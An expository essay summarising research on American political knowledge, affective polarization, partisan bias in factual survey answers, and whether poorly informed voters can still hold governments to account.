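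Prior tested this on 2,358 Americans in early 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again in April 2003. Participants ranked their favourite television genres from a list of ten, including news, sitcoms, sports and soap operas. Half left news out of their top four but didn't say they disliked it. Prior then used people's tastes and their access to cable and the internet to predict their political knowledge in 2003, controlling for what they had known a year earlier.

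In Prior's analysis, among people with both cable and home internet access, those who liked news most scored about 27% higher on political knowledge than those who liked it least. Liking news made almost no difference among people with neither.

| Rank of news among ten genres | Share of people | Estimated effect of cable and internet on score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | +1.1 |
| Second | 11% | +0.6 |
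| Third | 14% | +0.2 |
| Fourth | 17% | −0.3 |
| Lower, but not disliked | 50% | −0.7 |
| Disliked | 3% | −1.2 |

Most predicted scores lay between 8 and 10. The effects average about −0.3 when weighted by group size, so the average score would fall slightly while the gap between the extremes grew by more than two points. These estimates are rough, with wide margins of error, but they show that the average can barely change while the distribution of knowledge changes a lot.

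Prior did not assign cable at random, and people who buy it may differ from those who don't. Controlling for earlier knowledge addresses the most obvious objection, that news lovers with cable had known more all along. The cable result also held up in ANES data from 1996 and 2000, where people with cable who strongly preferred entertainment knew about 20% less than those who preferred news. The internet result did not hold up in those surveys, where internet access had no significant effect on how strongly people's tastes predicted their knowledge.

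The decline since 2016 has come among Americans, both old and young, who used to follow the news all or most of the time. That doesn't look much like the decline Prior described, in which people with little interest in news escape it as soon as they can. The share of Americans who hardly ever follow the news has risen only from 5% to 7%. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, the group it classes as "news lovers" has also shrunk, from 29% in 2021 to 22%. More choice alone doesn't seem to explain this, since it should have left that group with at least as much news to follow as before.

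Social media may also have restored some of the accidental exposure to political news that cable took away. In early 2025, 54% of Americans told Pew that they mostly get political news because they happen to come across it, and 45% because they look for it. But people learn about politics less reliably from a feed than they did from the evening bulletin, because a feed adapts to what each user likes and shows fewer political posts to somebody who never stops at them.

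### What people retain

In September 2025 Pew asked its panel four multiple-choice questions and told people not to look up the answers. Of the 5,195 respondents, 86% knew that a tariff is a tax on imports, 73% knew that Republicans controlled the Senate, and 73% knew that they controlled the House. When shown the name of their state's governor, 80% could pick out the office that person held.

Pew Research Center sorted people into four groups by political activity, community involvement, religious attendance and attention to news. It called the two more engaged groups Mobilizers and Connectors, and the two less engaged ones Spectators and Outsiders. Pew's *Less engaged groups are more likely to answer 'not sure'* shows that 86% of Connectors and 58% of Outsiders knew which party controlled the House. Only 4% of each group named the wrong party, and the remaining 38% of Outsiders were not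 sure. Mobilizers gave wrong answers more often than Outsiders on all four questions, so people disengaged from politics mostly lack information and seldom hold false beliefs about these facts.

That fits Prior's account, but in Pew Research Center's *Adults with college degrees are more likely to correctly answer factual questions*, schooling matters at least as much as engagement.

| All four answers right | College degree | Some college | High school or less |
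|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizers | 83% | 66% | 41% |
| Connectors | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| Spectators | 67% | 61% | 46% |
| Outsiders | 57% | 45% | 31% |

Outsiders with a degree did better than Mobilizers who had not gone beyond high school. Prior had found that a taste for news predicted learning better than education did, but he measured what people learned in a single year. Their first score probably already reflected most of what schooling contributes. Pew's groups also reflect churchgoing and volunteering, which don't necessarily teach people who runs the Senate. Pew surveyed the groups only once, so the results can't show whether the gap between them has grown.

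In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (2024), Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat tested knowledge of recent events more directly, with monthly quizzes on major political stories given to 15,000 people across 11 surveys. Faced with a true story and a fake one, 47% of people confidently chose the true one, 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the other half were uncertain. The American Economic Association, which published the study, says that 82% pick the true story on average when the unsure are included. These figures imply that about 70% of the uncertain half would pick correctly, compared with 50% if they were guessing, so they have absorbed some of the news.

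The differences between people were large. In an earlier paper, *Measuring Voters' Knowledge of Political News*, Angelucci and Prat used 11 monthly samples of 1,000 voters and found that the best-informed third were 97% more likely than the least-informed third to know the main story of the month. They also found a gap of more than 14 percentage points between social groups on a typical story. Many people hear little or nothing about even heavily covered events. Of the 32 news topics tracked in Marquette Law School's *Attention to news in 2025*, the least followed was President Trump's tour of Asia in October, which 24% of Americans had heard or read a lot about.

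The question of which party controls the House gives the nearest thing to a fair comparison of current-affairs knowledge over time. In 2007, 76% of Americans knew the answer, compared with 73% in 2025, and in both years one party held both chambers. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance or to the move from telephone to online interviews. Annenberg's question on the three branches of government shows no recent decline either, but people learn that fact mainly at school, so a fall in news use would take years to affect the results.

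One question about the House is weak evidence that less attention has done no harm. Control of Congress is also among the easiest political facts to learn by accident, because so many stories about other topics mention it. If people are learning less, "not sure" answers should increase first on less prominent facts and among less engaged people. Pew could measure this by asking the same kinds of people the same four questions again and comparing the results with its 2025 survey.

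## How has party hostility grown, and does it distort factual judgement?

Americans feel much colder towards the party they oppose than they did in 2000. The trend varies across other rich democracies, and in some of them the gap between how people feel about their own party and about other parties has narrowed. Party loyalty biases Americans' answers to factual questions, but by less than the growth in hostility might suggest.

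People use "polarization" for three different trends. Politicians from opposing parties may move apart on policy. Voters may sort themselves, with liberals in one party and conservatives in the other. Supporters of each party may also come to dislike the other side more, which is called affective polarization. Carnegie Endowment (2023) divides the research into two generations, the first on policy differences between politicians and the second on emotional dislike among ordinary people.

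Sorting is easy to mistake for a change of opinion. In a hypothetical electorate, 50 liberals and 50 conservatives are split between two equal parties. At first the Democrats have 30 liberals and 20 conservatives, and years later they have 45 liberals and 5 conservatives. The two parties' supporters now disagree far more than before, even though people have only changed which party they support.

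### Measuring dislike

ANES interviewers ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where higher ratings are warmer and 50 is neutral. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 points. The average gap among people who support a party is the usual measure of affective polarization.

*Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) found that this average had grown by about 30 points since 2000. Much of the growth came from ratings of the opposing party, which fell from an average of 41 in 2000 to 19 in 2024.

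Part of that 22-point fall comes from a change in how the survey is conducted. The ANES added an online sample in 2012, and people rate the opposing party about 6 to 8 points lower when they answer without an interviewer, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). Among those who spoke to an interviewer in 2024, the average rating was 26, which is 15 points below the 2000 figure. The move online may therefore account for about a third of the apparent fall. The rest looks genuine, and Druckman and colleagues found the same general trend using only face-to-face interviews.

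Some of the recorded growth in dislike since the 1970s may come from a change in the ANES question. Until 1982 the survey asked for feelings about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and since then it has asked about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". Good Authority cites research suggesting that a question about a party makes people think mainly of its leaders and activists, whom they like less than its ordinary supporters.

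The feeling thermometer doesn't measure hatred. Someone who rates the other party 20 out of 100 may still get on well with neighbours who vote for it. Druckman and colleagues note that research has found no direct relationship between affective polarization and political violence.

### Trust in institutions

Americans also feel they have much less say in government than they used to. Druckman and colleagues combined two ANES questions, on whether people like the respondent have a say in what the government does and whether officials care what they think. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score fell from 68 in 1952 to 47 in 2000 and 22 in 2024.

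In the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, confidence in banks, Congress, education, medicine, organized religion, the press and television has dropped considerably over the decades. Confidence in science and the Supreme Court has dropped sharply only in recent years. It has stayed about level or risen slightly for the military, major companies and organized labour.

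The parties now also trust different institutions. In the 1970s they clearly disagreed about only two of the twelve the survey covers. Republicans had more confidence in major companies, and Democrats had more in organized labour. Today Democrats have more confidence in education, medicine, the press, science and television, while Republicans have more in the military, organized religion and the Supreme Court. In a lecture covered in the University of Michigan's *States of Distrust* (2026), James Druckman said Americans are more polarized in their trust in scientists than in almost any other institution.

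This split could divide people's factual beliefs even if nobody reasoned badly. Hardly anyone can personally check a vaccine trial or an inflation figure, so people depend on institutions to do it. If Democrats and Republicans trust different institutions, they can reach different beliefs while each group follows the sources it considers reliable.

These surveys may miss some of the most distrustful people. Only 33% of the people the ANES approached for face-to-face interviews in 2024 took part, and Trump supporters are less likely than others to agree to such surveys. If people who refuse also trust institutions less, true confidence is lower than the surveys show. The choice of starting point also affects the trend, because the later twentieth century may have been an unusually good period.

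### Other democracies

In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro converted party ratings from 149 surveys in twelve rich democracies to a common scale from 0 to 100. In countries with several parties, they measured the gap between each person's rating of their own party and the average of their ratings of the others, giving larger parties more weight. Suppose a voter gives their own party 80, gives 60 to a party with 30% of all party supporters, and gives 20 to a party with 20% of them. The weighted average for the other parties is 44, so the gap is 36 points.

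| Country | Change in the gap per decade (points) | Number of surveys |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | 17 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | 6 |
| France | +2.6 | 6 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | 12 |
| Canada | +1.5 | 11 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | 10 |
| Japan | −0.3 | 6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | 10 |
| Britain | −1.1 | 9 |
| Norway | −1.5 | 10 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | 10 |
| Germany | −3.7 | 42 |

The series start around 1980 in most countries and run for about four decades. Only the American and Danish rises and the Swedish and German falls are statistically significant. The Swiss rise is nearly as steep as the American one but is based on only six surveys.

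The United States looks less exceptional in the period since 2000. The estimated trend in party hostility was upward in every country except Britain and Germany. The American rise was still the steepest, but it differed significantly only from the trends in Australia, Norway and Germany.

These differences between countries count against some popular explanations, including the idea that the internet alone caused the growth in hostility. Boxell and colleagues found that trends in online news use, income inequality, trade and immigration had either a weak or a negative relationship with trends in hostility. Hostility tended to grow more in countries where politicians moved further apart, voters sorted more clearly between parties, the number of private 24-hour news channels increased, or the nonwhite share of the population grew. The relationship was strongest for the nonwhite share and the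 distance between politicians. But twelve countries are too few to separate these possible causes, and politicians may also move apart because their voters have become more hostile.

A stable gap can also hide growing hostility. Suppose people rate their own party 8 out of 10 and the others 3, then 7 and 2 some years later. The gap is still 5 points, but relative to the neutral midpoint of 5, people now dislike the other parties more than they like their own, which wasn't true before.

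Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, found roughly this pattern in surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. Their countries differ somewhat from those of Boxell and colleagues and include Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. People's ratings of their own party fell in eleven of the twelve countries, and their ratings of other parties fell in nine. In recent elections, dislike has outweighed liking in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. British voters have therefore become more negative about parties, even though Boxell and colleagues found no growth in the country's gap between own-party and other-party ratings.

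### The case that partisans reject facts

*The American Voter*, a 1960 study of how Americans choose between candidates, described party loyalty as a "perceptual screen" through which people tend to see whatever favours their side. The best-known evidence comes from a 1988 ANES question about how unemployment had changed since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. The political scientist Larry Bartels found that more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) cites this result and a similar one from 1996. The budget deficit had fallen sharply under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, and 39% of Democrats knew this, compared with 25% of Republicans. Most Democrats missed the good news about their own president, which suggests ignorance as well as bias.

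Americans' general view of the country changes even more abruptly. In Pew Research Center's *On the Country’s 250th Anniversary* (2026), 10% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats were satisfied with the way things were going in October 2024, just before Donald Trump won the presidential election. By early February 2025 the figures were 65% and 12%, though daily life had not changed that much in four months.

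But satisfaction is an opinion, and a new president is a good reason to feel differently about the country. This gap also has not grown steadily along with hostility. Republicans were 45 points more satisfied than Democrats in July 2004, under George W. Bush, and 46 points more satisfied in January 2026.

### Paying people for correct answers

When a Democrat says in an ordinary survey that unemployment rose under Reagan, researchers can't tell whether she believes it, knows that it fell but refuses to give him credit, or has no idea and guesses that a Republican president did badly.

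Prior and colleagues tried to do so by giving people a reason to be accurate. They used two nationally representative online surveys, one with 618 respondents in 2004, from the Prior and Lupia experiment described earlier, and one with 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five factual questions on subjects such as unemployment, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance, with a time limit that made it hard to look up the answers. Some respondents, chosen at random, earned $1 per correct answer in 2004 or $2 in 2008. In 2008 another group got no money but read a message asking them to answer as accurately as they could.

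The researchers measured bias by comparing errors that favoured a respondent's party with errors that favoured the other one. Someone who knows nothing should make both kinds about equally often. Without an incentive, 39.6% of answers were errors favouring the respondent's party and 28.1% were errors favouring the other, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced it to 6.1 points. In 2008, asking people to be accurate worked about as well as paying them.

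| 2008 survey | No incentive | Request for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flattering own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors flattering the other party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Partisan bias (points) | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Some partisans evidently use factual questions to cheer for their side. The request for accuracy hardly raised the share of correct answers. It mostly replaced errors that favoured people's own party with errors that favoured the other, as if they were guessing more even-handedly. Payment, however, raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% across both surveys. That is more than chance would explain, although the smaller rise in 2008 could be due to chance on its own. Cheering therefore seems to hide some knowledge, but much of the bias looks like guesswork.

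Without incentives, politically knowledgeable people were the most biased, but incentives removed that pattern. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to increase the bias and reduce the effect of the incentives, though neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance.

John Bullock and colleagues found broadly similar results in 2015. They paid some people for correct answers and added a smaller payment for admitting that they did not know. These payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers, partly because many people said "don't know" when they were paid for it.

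Matthew Graham later reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles, covering 242 survey questions on which researchers had tried to discourage partisan answers. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, cheering explains about a quarter of the gap, compared with nearly half in the earlier experiments by Prior and colleagues.

The remaining three-quarters may not all be sincere belief, since a dollar or two may be too little to stop a determined partisan from cheering. But other evidence suggests that much of it is sincere. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) offered people payment and let them search for information before answering, and found that cheering inflated the gaps only modestly. A more recent study, described by Dolan (2025) in *Expressive responding not to blame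 for partisan economic views after Trump win*, suggests that the parties' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may also have been sincere.

### How large the gaps are

The famous examples also exaggerate how far apart the parties usually are on factual questions. Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding*, collected 187 factual questions with some relevance to party politics from 47 surveys conducted between 1986 and 2016. On average, the share of correct answers was 6.5 percentage points higher in the party that the fact favoured. Fewer than a third of the gaps exceeded 10 points, although the largest was 49. On 28% of the questions, the party that the fact favoured had the lower share of correct answers.

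For comparison, Roush and Sood cite an average difference of 36 points between the parties on political values. Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about values than about facts, at least on the questions pollsters ask. Both parties averaged only about 42% correct on the factual questions, so shared ignorance was a larger problem there than partisan disagreement.

Vague answer options were the clearest cause of large partisan gaps. If unemployment rises from 4.0% to 4.2% under a Republican president, a Democrat may call this "worse" and a Republican "about the same", even if both know the exact figures. Questions with vague options had gaps about 6.6 points wider than other questions. Bartels's unemployment question used such options, though a fall from 7.1% to 5.5% is hard to describe as no change.

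The collection ends in 2016, so it can't show whether factual gaps have widened as hostility has grown since then. Gaps seemed larger on subjects with widespread misinformation, such as whether Barack Obama is a Muslim, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

### When both sides see the same evidence

A gap at one moment doesn't show whether people would respond to better information. A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper seemed to show that they would not. Students for and against the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and both groups reported that their original views had grown stronger. But the students judged for themselves how their views had changed, and there was no comparison group that read nothing.

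In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock describes a stronger design. He randomly assigned people to see persuasive information or none, then compared the two groups' views on the policy. With Andrew Guess, he ran large experiments of this kind on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides tended to shift their views a little in the direction of the information, and by similar amounts.

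Coppock's finding explains why persuasion is easy to overlook. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and good evidence in its favour raises the figures to 74% and 34%. Both groups have responded, but the gap is still 40 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the evidence had made no difference.

These experiments are good evidence that unwelcome information does not usually backfire, but weaker evidence about daily life, where people choose their sources and can ignore information that an experimenter would have shown them. Most of Coppock's work also concerns policy opinions, which can shift without any change in factual beliefs.

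People may also accept a fact without changing their loyalties. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence for insincere answers "limited and ambiguous" and argue that partisans often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties they already have. A Republican who admits, when paid two dollars, that the deficit fell under Clinton can find another reason to oppose him. If Malka and Adelman are right, successfully correcting a person's mistaken belief will often leave their vote unchanged.

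The distance between the parties also helps voters by making party positions easier to learn, which probably explains the gains that Turney found. Good Authority argues that citizens notice this distance and understandably feel cooler towards a party offering an increasingly different programme. But the benefit comes from the difference in policies, and dislike adds nothing to it. A voter who knows what each party wants may still misjudge how well the opposing party has governed.

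## Can voters hold governments to account without knowing much?

Voters who know little about politics can still remove a government that serves them badly, but only under conditions that elections often fail to meet. Their ignorance matters if they choose differently from informed voters and the difference changes who wins or what governments do. Low scores on survey questions can't settle this, because people can vote well without knowing how long a senator serves.

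### Why staying ignorant can be rational

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) treated political ignorance as a sensible response to large elections. In his account, learning one more fact is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and any money it takes. For a voter, that benefit is the gain from having the better party in power, multiplied by the chance that a single vote decides the election.

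The rational ignorance argument is that becoming informed isn't worth a voter's time, because her vote is so unlikely to decide the election. Suppose, using invented figures, that the better party would be worth $10,000 to her and that her vote has a one in ten million chance of being decisive. Her expected gain from choosing correctly is a tenth of a cent, which is less than even a minute of her reading time is worth.

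Everyone might be better off if everyone were informed, because parties would then have to serve the majority to win. But each person gets that benefit whether or not she informs herself, and she can't produce it alone. National defence poses the same problem, and governments solve it by taxing people. Downs saw no equivalent for political knowledge, because it is hard to measure, people disagree about what citizens should know, and compulsion would be intolerably intrusive. Democracies had gone no further than making young people take civics lessons.

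Some people still have good reasons to learn. They may enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or the government. Downs thought the last reason tilted policy towards producers. A steelmaker will study a tariff on steel closely because it matters a lot to their business, while a consumer has little reason to, because it adds only a little to the price of the many things they buy. Consumers may therefore lose even though they outnumber steelmakers.

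The same arithmetic seems to imply that hardly anyone should vote, yet millions do. Downs answers that voting takes very little time or effort. A sense of duty probably also leads people to vote, and it could lead them to follow the news. His theory therefore explains why voters have little incentive to learn, but it doesn't show how little they will know.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers don't reflect real opinions. His evidence came from Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. From voting records in Congress, Converse estimated that 18 in 20 congressmen would have taken the same side both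 times.

People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the second and third about equally well. If opinions had drifted gradually, the first answers would have predicted the second better than the third. Converse realised that the equal predictions could be explained if some people never changed their minds and the rest answered at random. For example, if 30% have fixed views and 70% pick a side at random each time, 65% (13 in 20) will take the same side twice.

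This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electricity. Fewer than 20% of people seemed to have a real opinion on this question. The model fitted other questions less well, probably because some people had genuinely changed their minds. Political scientists call the random answers "non-attitudes".

A vague question could also produce unstable answers from people who do have views. Converse checked this by looking at people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and found that they answered the same questions much more consistently. This is good evidence against that explanation, but it isn't conclusive, since people who care about a subject may also be better at guessing what a vague question means.

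Converse found that different controversies attracted different people. Someone with firm views on race, for example, might have none on foreign aid. Converse called the people who cared about a particular issue an "issue public". Party loyalty was also far more stable than any of the policy opinions. A poll majority on an obscure policy may therefore mean little, even while a smaller group is watching the government closely.

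### Information shortcuts

Voters may not need detailed knowledge if they can rely on someone else's through an information shortcut, a simple signal such as a party label or an endorsement. The best-known evidence comes from California in 1988, when voters faced five complicated and competing ballot propositions on insurance. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* lists who was behind them, and its *State Election Returns* gives the results.

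| Proposition | Main backer | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 41.0% |
| 101 | A dissident insurer | 13.3% |
| 103 | Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner | 51.1% |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 25.3% |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 46.7% |

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, compared how well-informed and poorly informed voters voted on five ballot propositions. Poorly informed voters who knew which propositions the insurance industry supported voted almost exactly like the best-informed voters, differing by less than 2.5 percentage points on each proposition. Those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position differed from the best-informed voters by 8 to 49 points.

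The study's knowledge test was too generous because it awarded points for boxes left blank. More than half of people guessing at random could have counted as well informed. Marking the same answers more strictly widens the gap for people with the shortcut to between 3 and 8 points, compared with 11 to 36 points for those with neither kind of knowledge. The results still support a weaker version of Lupia's conclusion. However, voters didn't acquire the shortcut at random, so those who had it may have differed in other ways.

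The California vote also shows how a shortcut can fail. Insurers spent at least $60 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that appeared to represent consumers. A voter who trusted such a group without knowing who paid for it would have followed the insurers' advice by mistake.

Larry Bartels, a leading critic of the theory, objects that its supporters rarely check whether a shortcut is reliable. In one of his examples, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale in Texas in 1976 without removing the husk. Samuel Popkin had argued that Mexican-American voters could reasonably take this as a sign of how well Ford understood them. Bartels replies in *The Irrational Electorate* that nobody knows whether Ford cared less about their concerns than his rival Ronald Reagan did. Bartels also cites experiments in which people rated candidates' competence from photographs alone. Candidates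 who looked competent were considerably more likely to win, and their advantage was largest among less informed voters.

Shortcuts may even be least helpful to the voters who need them most, those who know little about politics. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, ran mock presidential campaigns and tracked how people used five shortcuts, including party, endorsements, polls and candidates' appearance. Using these shortcuts generally made political experts more likely to choose the candidate who suited them best, but made novices less likely to do so.

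Party cues require some background knowledge, even though they seem the easiest shortcut. Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023), in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, described six unnamed members of the House of Representatives and asked people how each had voted on five prominent bills. The parties had split on four of the bills, while the fifth, a pandemic relief act, had broad support. Anyone who followed the party label on those four bills and assumed everyone backed the relief act would have got all 30 answers right.

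| Correct answers | State legislators | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| Given party only | 95% | 62% |
| Given party and two other facts | 91% | 59% |
| Given party and six other facts | 80% | 60% |
| Overall | 86% | 60% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the public gained little from the labels, and even the most attentive tenth averaged only 62%. Members of the public earned 50 cents for the whole survey and may not have tried hard, while the 72 legislators were about 1% of those invited and probably unusually keen. But the gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss. People can use a party label to work out how a politician probably voted only if they know which party supported the bill, and the better knowledge of party positions that Turney found on broad issues may not extend to individual bills.

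Voters who follow a party may also take their views from it, in which case those views can't guide the party. In the 2000 presidential campaign, more than a tenth of television campaign coverage was about plans to privatise Social Security, the public pension system. By election day, voters' views on privatisation closely matched their choice of candidate. According to Bartels, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that few people had changed their vote because of the issue. Most had learned where their preferred candidate stood and adopted the same position.

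### Averaging across many voters

Mistaken votes do no harm if they cancel out. Lau and Redlawsk estimate that about 75% of voters in recent presidential elections chose the candidate they would have preferred if fully informed. If voters' true preferences split 52 to 48, and 30% of each side mistakenly votes for the other candidate, the more popular candidate still wins with 50.8%. But if the error rate is 32% among her supporters and 28% among her opponent's, she loses with 48.8%.

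The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently, and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
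|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, about 5,101 should choose correctly, which is 100 more than a bare majority. Chance typically moves that total by about 50 votes in either direction, so it rarely erases the lead. By the same arithmetic, a large electorate is almost certain to choose wrongly if each voter is right slightly less than half the time.

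An informed minority can also be enough to produce a correct majority. If 10% of voters know the right answer and the other 90% split evenly, 55% choose correctly. But if the other voters lean 60 to 40 towards the wrong answer, only 46% do. The majority is wrong once more than about 56% of the uninformed voters choose the wrong answer.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro used American opinion data to make the case for averaging. In Lau and Redlawsk's summary, public opinion as a whole looks much more stable and reasonable than individuals' answers would suggest. This is compatible with Converse's findings because random answers largely cancel out in a big sample, so changes in the total mostly reflect people with real views.

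Bartels objects that real errors are neither random nor independent. Millions of people may misunderstand the same fact or see the same misleading advertisement. In the extreme case where all 10,001 voters copied one commentator who was right 51% of the time, the majority would also be right 51% of the time.

Rational ignorance poses another problem. Condorcet's result improves as the electorate grows, but Downs's reasoning implies that people in a larger electorate learn less, because each vote matters less. Martinelli's *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003) works out which effect is stronger. In his model, a voter can put effort into getting information that raises her chance of being right above 50%, and she gets less of it as the electorate grows.

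The majority can still do well if each voter's advantage over chance shrinks slowly enough as the electorate grows. For example, 10,001 voters who are right 51% of the time and about a million voters who are right 50.1% of the time both choose correctly about 98% of the time. In Martinelli's model, if learning even a little takes real effort, voters in a large electorate learn nothing and the majority does no better than a coin toss. If learning a little takes almost no effort, the majority can do better than chance, and under some conditions it becomes almost certain to be right.

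Martinelli thinks it realistic that voters can get some information with almost no effort, because they pick up political news in everyday life. His result shows that voters who each know little can still make a good collective choice. But it assumes that voters' errors are independent, which Bartels disputes. The model also implies that large elections are nearly always close, so landslides suggest that something outside the model is influencing voters.

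### Estimating what informed voters would choose

To find out whether errors cancel in practice, researchers estimate information effects. An information effect is the difference between the opinions people hold and those they would probably hold if fully informed.

To estimate what a fully informed public would think, researchers measure each respondent's knowledge, then use a statistical model to estimate how opinions differ between informed and uninformed people of the same age, sex, income, education and so on. They compare similar people, rather than just polling the best informed, because the best informed also tend to be richer and better educated. They then use the model to predict how each respondent would answer if she became informed and nothing else about her changed, and average these predictions.

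| Invented example | Share of public | Informed | Support among the informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 25% | 50% | 30% |

In this example, 43% of the public supports the policy. If everyone became informed, 60% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates would support it. Overall support would then be 54%, so the information effect is 11 points. Polling only people who are already informed would give 56%, because graduates are overrepresented among them.

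Bartels applied a similar method in 1996 to the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, individuals' chances of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what they would have been with full information, while the overall results differed by about three points. Averaging across voters therefore removed much of the error, but the remainder could still decide a close election. The remaining error favored incumbent presidents, who did almost five points better than they would have done with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates, who did almost two points better.

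Knowledge also affects people's policy opinions. A reply to Lupia on the economics website Econlib cites research by Scott Althaus and others showing that people of similar backgrounds want systematically different policies depending on how much they know. If shortcuts worked perfectly, those differences should disappear.

But these estimates may not isolate the effect of knowledge, because people who follow politics may also differ from others in values or personality, which the models mostly leave out. The models can also produce spurious patterns. When a model like Bartels's used the number of adults in a household instead of political knowledge, that number significantly improved the model's fit in three of the five presidential elections from 1992 to 2008. Experiments can separate the effect of knowledge from that of values or personality by giving facts to people chosen at random. Martin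 Gilens found that specific policy facts did change opinions, although other experiments have found less effect.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2021), in *Do we live in a 'Post-Truth' era?*, used information effects to test whether facts had come to matter less. He reasoned that if people now choose policies mainly out of group loyalty, learning more should change their views less than it once did. He estimated these effects on six questions in the 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016 ANES surveys. Respondents counted as informed if they scored in roughly the top quarter on four knowledge questions, which covered the House majority, the Speaker, the vice president and the chief justice.

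The effects clearly shrank on immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples. The pattern was less clear on the death penalty and the size of government. The effects on presidential preference were small throughout. Full information would have raised support for the Republican by about 0.2 points in 2004 and 2.5 in 2008, and lowered it by 0.1 in 2016. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that the evidence fits the claim that facts have lost influence.

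A more mundane explanation is that fewer respondents were left to inform, since the share who counted as informed rose from 11% in 2004 to 47% in 2016. Suppose becoming informed raises a person's chance of supporting a policy by 20 points. Informing everybody would then raise total support by 18 points if 11% were already informed, but by only 11 points if 47% were. The total effect shrinks by 40% even though becoming informed affects each person as much as before.

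Ahlstrom-Vij considers whether people had learned more, and replies that they were still far from knowing everything, so further knowledge should still have changed their views. This reply doesn't solve the problem, because his model can only raise people's knowledge to the level of the top quarter. The increase in knowledge also may not be real. The biggest jump, from 13% to 35%, came in 2012, when the ANES added online interviews, and Turney found almost no change in general political knowledge in the same surveys. Ahlstrom-Vij's study is therefore weak evidence that facts have lost their influence.

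### Voting on results

Voters could ignore policy and judge a government by how things have gone, an approach known as retrospective voting. In 1981 the political scientist Morris Fiorina pointed out that even uninformed citizens "know what life has been like during the incumbent's administration". If they remove governments after bad years and keep them after good ones, politicians have a reason to govern well.

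Holding a government to account still requires voters to remember the whole term and to know what the government was responsible for. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters do neither well. They compared presidential elections since the late 1940s with average income growth over each four-year term. Pacific Standard's *The Short-Attention-Span Electorate* reports that they found no evidence that voters reward growth over the full term. Voters responded mainly to the economy around election time.

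This short memory can change who governs. Bartels reports that incomes grew more under Democratic presidents overall, but grew more under Republican presidents in election years. He estimates that this difference in timing was large enough to decide the elections of 1952, 1968 and 2000 in the Republicans' favour. Voters' short memory also gives any government a reason to boost the economy just before an election.

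Voting during the Great Depression suggests that voters often reward luck. Americans replaced Republicans with Democrats, while the British and Australians replaced Labour governments with conservative ones. Swedes moved from conservatives to liberals and then to social democrats. The economy improved in each country, and whichever party was in power at the time went on to dominate politics for a decade or more. Bartels thinks it far-fetched that all these electorates had independently worked out which economic policy was best.

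Achen and Bartels's most famous example is a series of shark attacks in New Jersey in the summer of 1916, which killed four people and emptied beach resorts. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost as much as 10% of his expected vote that autumn in towns where attacks occurred. They also find that presidents' parties lost votes in states with droughts or unusually wet weather.

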